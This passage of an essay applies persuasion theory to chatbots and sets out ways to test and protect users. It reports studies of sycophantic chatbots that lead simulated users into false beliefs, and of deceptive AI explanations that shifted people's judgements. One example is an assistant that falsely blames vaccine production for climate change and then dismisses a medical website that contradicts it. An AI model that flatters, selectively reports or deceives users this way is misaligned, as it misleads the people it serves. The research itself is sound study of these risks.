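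Signals that never occur therefore weaken any test based on what happens. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* cites a 2025 result by Molavi for when a researcher sees only the distribution of a person's posteriors. Those posteriors are compatible with Bayes' rule and some model, possibly a wrong one, if and only if their average gives zero probability to everything that had a prior of zero. A researcher can run a stricter test by also asking people which posteriors they expect to hold, as Bohren and Hauser did in a 2023 paper.

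### Senders who know the odds better

A sender whose prior differs from the user's can expect to shift the user's belief on average. Alonso and Câmara show that this can work even on someone who already holds a more favourable view than the sender thinks the facts justify.

In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the project, which could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician can order a pilot test, and both understand what each result would mean.

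| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 1.5 | Benefit of 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's prior | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat's prior | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |

The politician thinks that if she ran a test revealing the exact benefit, his estimate would fall to 1.1 on average. She does better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the benefit must be 1 or 2, and he thinks 2 is five times as likely, so his estimate rises to 1.83. He sees a 60% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so he expects his estimate to stay at 1.7 on average. She sees a 90% chance, so she expects it to rise to 1.8 on average.

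A chatbot that knew the true frequencies better than a simulated user could exploit her in the same way by choosing what to look up. A tester who saw her average belief rise might mistake this information persuasion for model persuasion, but could tell them apart by checking her belief after each result. Alonso and Câmara prove that disagreement does not enlarge the set of posterior distributions a sender can produce, so the politician's test must still lower the bureaucrat's estimate after one of its results. By contrast, two conflicting models can raise a best-fit selector's belief after both results.

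### What fixed-prior users do capture

Simulated users with fixed priors can reveal much manipulation, especially when a chatbot selects its evidence or the user misjudges its honesty. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations with a chatbot that tends to tell users what they want to hear.

The simulated user weighs two hypotheses, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of them, choosing it with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each favouring the true hypothesis with probability 60%. In an impartial round, it reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic round, it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced,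 even if the claim is false. The user assumes every round is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false hypothesis once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each rate of sycophancy. Users very rarely became that sure of the false hypothesis when the chatbot was always impartial. They did so significantly more often when only a tenth of the rounds were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when every round was.

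Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose the user voices the false hypothesis. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can report a supporting fact unless both available facts favour the truth, so it does so 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. She went wrong much less often, but when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic, she still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. She was harder to protect from a chatbot that only selected true facts than from one that also invented them, perhaps because selection is harder to detect.

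None of this needs a new hypothesis or a new model, because both hypotheses are in the user's prior and she knows from the start what each fact implies. The simulated chatbot can't tell her that reassuring studies are just what a cover-up would produce, but the cases that prompted the research seem to involve ideas of that kind. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who used a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed that he was "trapped in a false universe". He is unlikely to have given that idea a 50% chance beforehand.

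They treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can be expected to resist being misled. If she can be misled in some way, people probably can be too. But a chatbot's explanation may change a real person's beliefs even if it cannot change hers.

### Users played by a chatbot

A designer could drop the explicit prior and ask an LLM to play the user. The LLM can take up any idea that the sender puts into words, but it may also agree too readily. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that chatbots were more sycophantic than people in real conversations, but that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. This was true from the simulated users' first reply, and they became more sycophantic as the conversation went on.

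Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to combine an LLM's command of language with explicit beliefs. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, records people's beliefs after every message in a debate with a chatbot instead of only before and after the debate. In one group of 84 debates, 44 people hardly changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

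The simulated user in PersuasionTrace is a Bayesian network, a diagram of beliefs joined by arrows. Each belief has a table of its probabilities given the beliefs that point to it. Moore and colleagues built one network for each of 27 propositions, such as "Social media are making people stupid". An LLM proposed four related beliefs and the arrows between them. Another LLM scored every combination of the beliefs being true or false, and the researchers fitted the tables to its scores. They then removed beliefs with no path to the proposition, which left an average of 3.45.

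In each round, an LLM splits the sender's message into separate claims. It judges which beliefs a claim concerns, which way it points, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program turns these judgements into a force and a direction between −1 and 1. For a claim with a positive direction, the odds of the belief are multiplied by:

likelihood ratio = 1 + force × direction

A claim with a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.3, which raises a belief from 50% to 57%. The change spreads to connected beliefs, and an LLM then writes the user's reply.

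Moore and colleagues compared this user with a plain LLM and with an LLM that had the network described in its instructions.

| | Bayesian network | Plain LLM | LLM told of the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Extra movement when the sender only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not measured |

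The clearest result is in the last row, where a sender who merely restated the proposition moved both LLM users more than GPT-5 did with real arguments, but moved the Bayesian network less. When the researchers ranked six senders, the one that restated the proposition came first with one LLM user, second with the other and last with the network. A developer who trained a chatbot on the LLM users could therefore reward tactics that would not work on people.

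The evidence that the network resembles people is weaker. An LLM assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind. The prediction errors are almost equal, but they come from a single proposition. The human error is based on how well one person's beliefs predict another's. Moore and colleagues treat the comparison of errors as a pilot.

PersuasionTrace also leaves out most model persuasion. In it, a message can strengthen or weaken an existing link between two beliefs, but it cannot add a belief or a link, or reverse a link's direction. Moore and colleagues suggest letting the network of beliefs change in future work, and connect this to theories in which persuasion changes the causal story a person adopts.

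However, the network's posteriors need not average to its prior, because the program doesn't account for a sender who would argue for the same side whatever the truth. Every supportive claim pushes the belief the same way. This follows from the update equations, so an inconsistency in such a user could come from believing claims too readily rather than from a change of model.

### A simulated user open to model persuasion

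A simulated user with the following design could reveal this influence. The design is an inference from the theories and experiments, and its parts have not been tested together.

1. Give the user a prior over states, a default model and a list of the signals she thinks possible. Keep a list of every model she has met so far, which at first contains only the default. Each model must state a probability for every possible signal in every state, including signals that have not occurred.

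2. Sort each message from the chatbot into reported facts, proposed models and new hypotheses. An LLM could do this, much as one splits messages into claims in PersuasionTrace. Facts go into the user's data. A proposed model goes on her list only if its probabilities for the signals add up to 1 in each state.

3. Apply an acceptance rule. In the simplest version, the user calculates the fit of every model on her list to all her data, adopts the best one and discards the answers of the rest. She then applies Bayes' rule to her original prior, so that she does not count the same data twice.

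4. When the chatbot raises a hypothesis she had left out, give it a share of her probability and shrink the old hypotheses in proportion, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Every model on her list also needs likelihoods for the new state. If the chatbot does not supply them, the designer must.

5. Save the user's state before the signal arrives. Run the conversation once for each possible signal, let the chatbot say what it likes each time, and record her final beliefs.

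6. Check whether these posteriors are Bayes-consistent. With two states, this means that the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest posterior, unless all of them equal it.

Several of these choices have no settled answer. No theory determines how much probability a new hypothesis should get, so a tester would have to try a range, perhaps from 1% to a third. A hypothesis that enters during the conversation had zero probability under the original prior, so any posterior that includes it automatically fails the check in the last step. The tester should report such cases separately from those in which only the model changed.

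The rule by which the simulated user accepts models matters most. Aina shows that, if a receiver has no default model, a sender can produce every set of posteriors under best-fit selection that it could produce in someone who averages the models or only leans towards the best one. Best-fit selection is therefore a cautious choice for a safety test. But a receiver with a default model, such as Pat, can end up further from his prior by averaging, so best-fit selection is not the worst case for everyone. A mix of best-fit selectors, one-stage updaters, Bayesians and users who occasionally pick the wrong model would be safer. The finding that training can target a very small minority suggests that the group need not contain many of each.

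The test also needs comparison groups, because a trusting Bayesian can fail the check in the last step too. One group should be fixed-prior users with the same starting beliefs. Another should see the same models whatever the signal is, and should know this, so that they can't infer anything from the choice of model. If only the best-fit selectors in that group end up with inconsistent beliefs, misplaced trust cannot be the cause. A third group should receive the same facts without any explanation, to show how much of the change in beliefs came from the models.

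The check is harder to run on people because a tester can restore a simulated user to an earlier state but not a person. Comparing two groups, one for each signal, is not enough. Suppose half of the people would move from 60% to 100% after a plus and to 50% after a minus, and the other half would do the reverse. Each person is Bayes-consistent, because 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% is 60%. Yet both groups would average 75%, above the 60% they started from. Aina and Schneider avoided this problem by giving the same person the same pair of models twice with different signals.

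Another option is to follow beliefs over many conversations. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) does this for AI agents, using the principle that a Bayesian should never be able to predict which way her next update will go. It also uses a test by Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose. With two states, the comparison for one update is between:

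movement = (posterior − prior)²

reduction in uncertainty = prior × (1 − prior) − posterior × (1 − posterior)

For a Bayesian with a correct model, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as a squared change in belief, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam use a ratio. In the two-model example, the best-fit selector has a movement of 0.11 and a reduction of 0.18 after either signal. She has become more certain than her movement justifies, so she would appear to underreact on this test, even though her belief has jumped by 33 percentage points.

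Measurement noise pushes the result the other way. If someone accidentally reports a belief that is too high, her next report will tend to be lower, so even a perfectly rational person will seem to overreact. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* uses earlier belief reports to correct for this. Without a correction, noise could hide the pattern that conflicting models produce.

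## AI explanations as a source of models

Tests with simulated users matter because chatbots, like the broker, often supply models. Suppose Pat shows a chatbot last year's returns and asks what they mean. A useful answer has to explain what produces such returns, perhaps that good managers usually have high years or that most high years are due to luck. The chatbot is then offering him a model, even if the answer is honest and no one meant to persuade him.

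A chatbot also has advantages that many human senders lack. It answers after learning that the year was high, so it can fit the model to the result. Pat's questions reveal what he believed beforehand, which determines how much a model can change his beliefs. The broker couldn't persuade both Pat and Oscar with one public message, but a chatbot can give each man a different account in private and try another if he rejects the first.

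*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an AI assistant whether vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. The assistant says yes and points to two industrial processes. Manufacturers use both, but there is no evidence that the processes emit much greenhouse gas. When the user finds a reputable medical website that contradicts this, the assistant replies that the site is too limited to cover such a complicated subject. The first answer mixes new facts with a false account of their effects. The second is closer to pure model persuasion, because it only reinterprets something the user has already read.

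### Hard to find, easy to check

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can judge a model but can't come up with one. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, looks for a reason in the theory of computation. His sender has a list of facts and may report any selection of them. The problem is to decide whether some selection raises the receiver's belief in a claim to a given threshold:

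P(claim | selected facts) = P(claim and selected facts) ÷ P(selected facts) ≥ threshold

Suppose a theft has nine equally likely suspects, three relatives of the victim and six members of staff, and the sender wants to blame a relative. The thief was left-handed, which fits one relative and three of the staff. The thief also had a key, which fits the same relative and the other three staff. Either fact alone lowers the probability that a relative did it from 33% to 25%, so a sender who judged the facts one at a time would discard both. Together, the two facts leave that relative as the only suspect.

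Anyone can check a proposed selection by crossing out the suspects it excludes and counting the rest. Finding one that works is harder, because 20 facts allow more than a million selections and 40 allow more than a trillion. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that solutions are quick to check, but a method that always found them quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

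His printed proof has a gap. It translates a known hard problem, choosing sets that cover every item without overlapping, into a choice of facts. But the translation ensures only that no item belongs to all the chosen sets. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition even though each pair overlaps. Also, no fact in his construction counts against the claim, so the sender can report everything.

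The theorem is still true, and a similar argument proves it. Suppose there are ten relatives, several staff and ten facts. Each fact clears a different relative and some of the staff, but never the butler. The sender wants to raise the probability that a relative did it to 7/8. She must clear all the staff except the butler and leave at least seven relatives under suspicion, so she can use at most three facts. Deciding whether three facts are enough is an example of the set cover problem, which is to decide whether a limited number of sets can cover every item on a list. With ten facts, she has only 120 groups of three to try, but with 100 facts and a limit of 30, she has about 3 × 10²⁵ groups of 30. Her problem is at least as hard as set cover, which is NP-complete.

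Wojtowicz argues that this asymmetry helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. They can follow an argument they would not have found themselves, but they can't tell from following it whether an omitted fact would overturn it. A receiver who could take in every fact at once would not need to search, because he could update on all of them in a single calculation. The theorem therefore concerns the difficulty of finding a persuasive selection of facts, not of finding the truth.

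Wojtowicz also applies the result to models, but he defines a model as the subset of facts that the receiver takes into account. This definition covers claims such as "only the last three companies count", but not every model in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's sense. If a receiver will entertain any likelihoods, the sender can use a formula to write down the best-fitting model for a given belief, without searching. The sender has to search when the explanation must consist of true facts or sound believable, as it usually must with real people.

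### What cheaper search would change

Persuasion has long required skilled labour. Wojtowicz cites a 1995 estimate that persuasion, including work in fields such as law, advertising and politics, accounts for a quarter of American GDP. If software can search for persuasive explanations cheaply, a sender could afford a separate search for each customer or voter. The same software could help receivers find what a sender has left out.

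A worst-case result does not establish how hard a typical search is. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is easy when each fact is a separate measurement and the sender wants the average to look high, since she can report only the highest ones. A sender also may not need the best possible selection. When the search is hard, a machine that tries selections a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time, because each extra fact doubles the number of selections.

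Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested a modest search for persuasive replies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source chatbots by 2.3 percentage points. Among chatbots from leading developers, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because the program had less varied replies to choose from.

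### An experiment with deceptive explanations

Danry and colleagues tested whether explanations make a false verdict more convincing. In their published article, 589 people judged news headlines. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also includes people who judged trivia.

Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation. The researchers generated the explanations by asking GPT-3, an early LLM, to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...".

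| Change in belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when the verdict came with an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. Many people may also have already leaned towards the truth, which left them more room to move away from it. The researchers did not preregister this comparison.

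Participants did check the explanations to some extent. When the verdict didn't follow from the explanation, they believed false headlines 0.35 points less. But people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection were no better protected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more when it came with a deceptive explanation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a default model that fits well protects people, but they can feel knowledgeable without having one.

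This experiment doesn't isolate model persuasion, because the explanations contained new factual claims. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour. Even a receiver whose model stayed fixed would find the headline more believable after reading about the tour, if they trusted the AI.

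### The evidence that facts persuade

The strongest evidence that chatbots persuade mainly with information comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100, between people the chatbot had tried to persuade and a control group.

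Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, ahead of instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated with persuasion at 0.76, though the margin of error was wide. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

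Some chatbots received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and some also received personal details such as age and party. This tailoring increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, which suggests that chatbots gain little from knowing a receiver's default model. However, participants whose chatbots weren't given this information could still reveal their reasoning as they talked.

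Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers these results good news. He argues that chatbots persuade as people do, with evidence and argument, and that whoever makes the case that best fits the truth has the advantage in the long run. The theory of model persuasion gives less reason for optimism, because a false account can fit the known facts better than the true one. The more persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

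But lying doesn't seem to be what made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one LLM to invent information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts.

### Could these experiments have detected model persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of interpretation separately because they did not give different groups the same facts with different accounts of what the facts meant. The instruction to use facts probably also changed the arguments that connected those facts to the conclusion. Counting claims doesn't separate facts from interpretation either, because a claim like "hospital waiting times rose because wards closed" is both checkable and a causal story.

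The storytelling instruction did not test model persuasion either, because it asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives, which need not explain anything the participant already knew. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, so other factors could also matter. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot persuades best by offering a clever reinterpretation with few facts.

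A direct test could adapt Barron and Fries's experiment, which included a condition where the adviser had no facts that the investor lacked. Researchers could replace the adviser with a chatbot and forbid it to add facts. One group would see only the company's record, and two others would also see one of two opposing accounts of it. Any difference between those two groups would come from the accounts.

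### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had each prepared for about eight hours. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a chatbot raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

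The chatbots wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. With these limits, the chatbots were only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of people and chatbots, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%.

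Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make a case seem strong, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument a particular person finds convincing. The last resembles best-fit selection, because a chatbot that offers more accounts has more chances to include a model the receiver will adopt. This is only one reading, and the experiment could not test it because the researchers told every chatbot in the opinion studies to persuade with information.

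Among people who returned 5 to 10 months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up recorded people's opinions but not how they interpreted later news, so it can't show whether any of them had kept a new model of the world.

### Chatbots that learn to persuade each other

Researchers can also study persuasion by having one LLM try to change another's mind. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases such a test on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, using claims from debate websites and other collections of arguments. One LLM, the sender, argues for a claim, and another, the receiver, chooses how far to agree with it. The sender's score is the payoff from the receiver's final choice minus the payoff without persuasion.

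Cheng and You report that stronger LLMs gain more, and that a small one can rival much larger ones after training that rewards it for persuading. The small model's skills also carry over to receivers not used in its training. To check that the receiving LLM behaves sensibly, they asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between one pair of LLMs. The reviewers generally found the receiver's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size.

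The theory behind the test covers only information persuasion, but the sender writes free text and could raise the score as easily with a new interpretation as with a new fact. A higher score therefore does not show which kind of persuasion produced it. The setup also differs from Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, where the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. In Cheng and You's training method, the sender learns the state before it writes, and the receiver sees only the message.

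### Which protections should work

The chatbot experiments above did not test the protections discussed here. The claims below are inferences from the theory and from experiments with human advisers or simple tasks.

There is only weak evidence that warnings help. They did not help the average investor in Barron and Fries's study, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. At best, warnings should help users who trust the chatbot too much, but not those who adopt whichever explanation best fits the data.

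Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. Their results suggest that this would help against explanations that don't support their conclusions, but it would not help against a false model that fits, because the conclusion follows from the model. Pat makes no logical error when he adopts the broker's best model and concludes that the fund is probably good.

Showing users the true model alongside the AI's explanation works only if the true model makes the facts probable. It should therefore protect people least where chance plays a large part, as with share prices or a short medical history. Investors in Barron and Fries's study could not tell the true account from an adviser's.

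Asking a second AI for a rival account has mixed support. A rival account can undo the effect of a misleading explanation, but it can undo the effect of a correct one just as easily, because competition between opposed persuaders tends to return people to their prior beliefs. If both chatbots learned from the approval of similar users, they might also give the same pleasing account. The user would do better to ask the second AI for evidence that would distinguish the two accounts, and then verify it.

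### Explanations that make predictions

A user can prevent a chatbot from fitting its explanation to the facts by asking for the explanation before the chatbot has them. Before last year's returns come out, Pat could ask how likely high returns would be for a good fund and for a bad one. He has to insist on a single answer. The averaging rule then applies again, so if high returns would raise his confidence in the fund, low returns must lower it. If the returns are already out, he can withhold them from the chatbot, provided it can't look them up.

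This protects him against tailoring, but not against a model that was wrong from the start, such as the claim in Ispano's theory that low returns are a good sign.

Testing an explanation on new data can expose a wrong model, but a single test may mislead. Suppose Pat's default model is correct and the broker has proposed her best model, under which good funds always have a high year and bad ones have one 18.75% of the time. Under both models, the first high year had a probability of 35%. Pat then sees a second year's returns and keeps whichever model better explains both years. The two years' returns are independent given the fund's quality.

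| Second year | Chance of this result | Fit of Pat's default | Fit of the broker's model | Belief Pat adopts | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46% | 16% | 23% | 88% | 69% |
| Low | 54% | 19% | 12% | 20% | 20% |

A little more than half the time, the second year shows that the broker's model is wrong. Otherwise it makes the model look better, and Pat's error grows from 14 percentage points to 19. More years would make the test more reliable, because good funds never have a low year under the broker's model, but a quarter of their years are low under the default.

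The test also fails if the sender can revise her explanation and still get credit for fitting the old data, as the broker could after a high year and then a low one. So Pat should judge a revised explanation only on results that come after the revision.

The theory most strongly supports unambiguous data, because no reinterpretation can restore a state that they rule out. The user needs clear facts rather than just more facts, because a chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation may be supplying a lot of ambiguous data, which gives it more room to interpret. The user should also get the decisive facts from a source other than the chatbot, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things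 up. In the vaccine example, the assistant explained away the medical website, so even an outside source helps only if the user won't accept such excuses.

### Correcting a false belief

The same kind of explanation can correct a mistake. Suppose a patient knows that 1% of people like him have a disease, and he tests positive for it. He believes the test detects 90% of cases and never gives a positive result to a healthy person, so he is certain he is ill. A chatbot explains that 9% of healthy people also test positive. A positive result is more likely under the chatbot's model (9.8%) than under his own (0.9%), so he adopts the chatbot's model, and his belief that he is ill falls from 100% to 9%.

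He has learned nothing new about his own body. In this case, he adopts the true model because it makes his result almost 11 times as probable as his mistaken model did.

Chatbots can change entrenched beliefs in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and others in which chatbots talked people into them. A correction can also go too far. If the chatbot told the patient that everyone tests positive, its model would fit his result perfectly, but he would put his chance of being ill at 1% when it is 9%.
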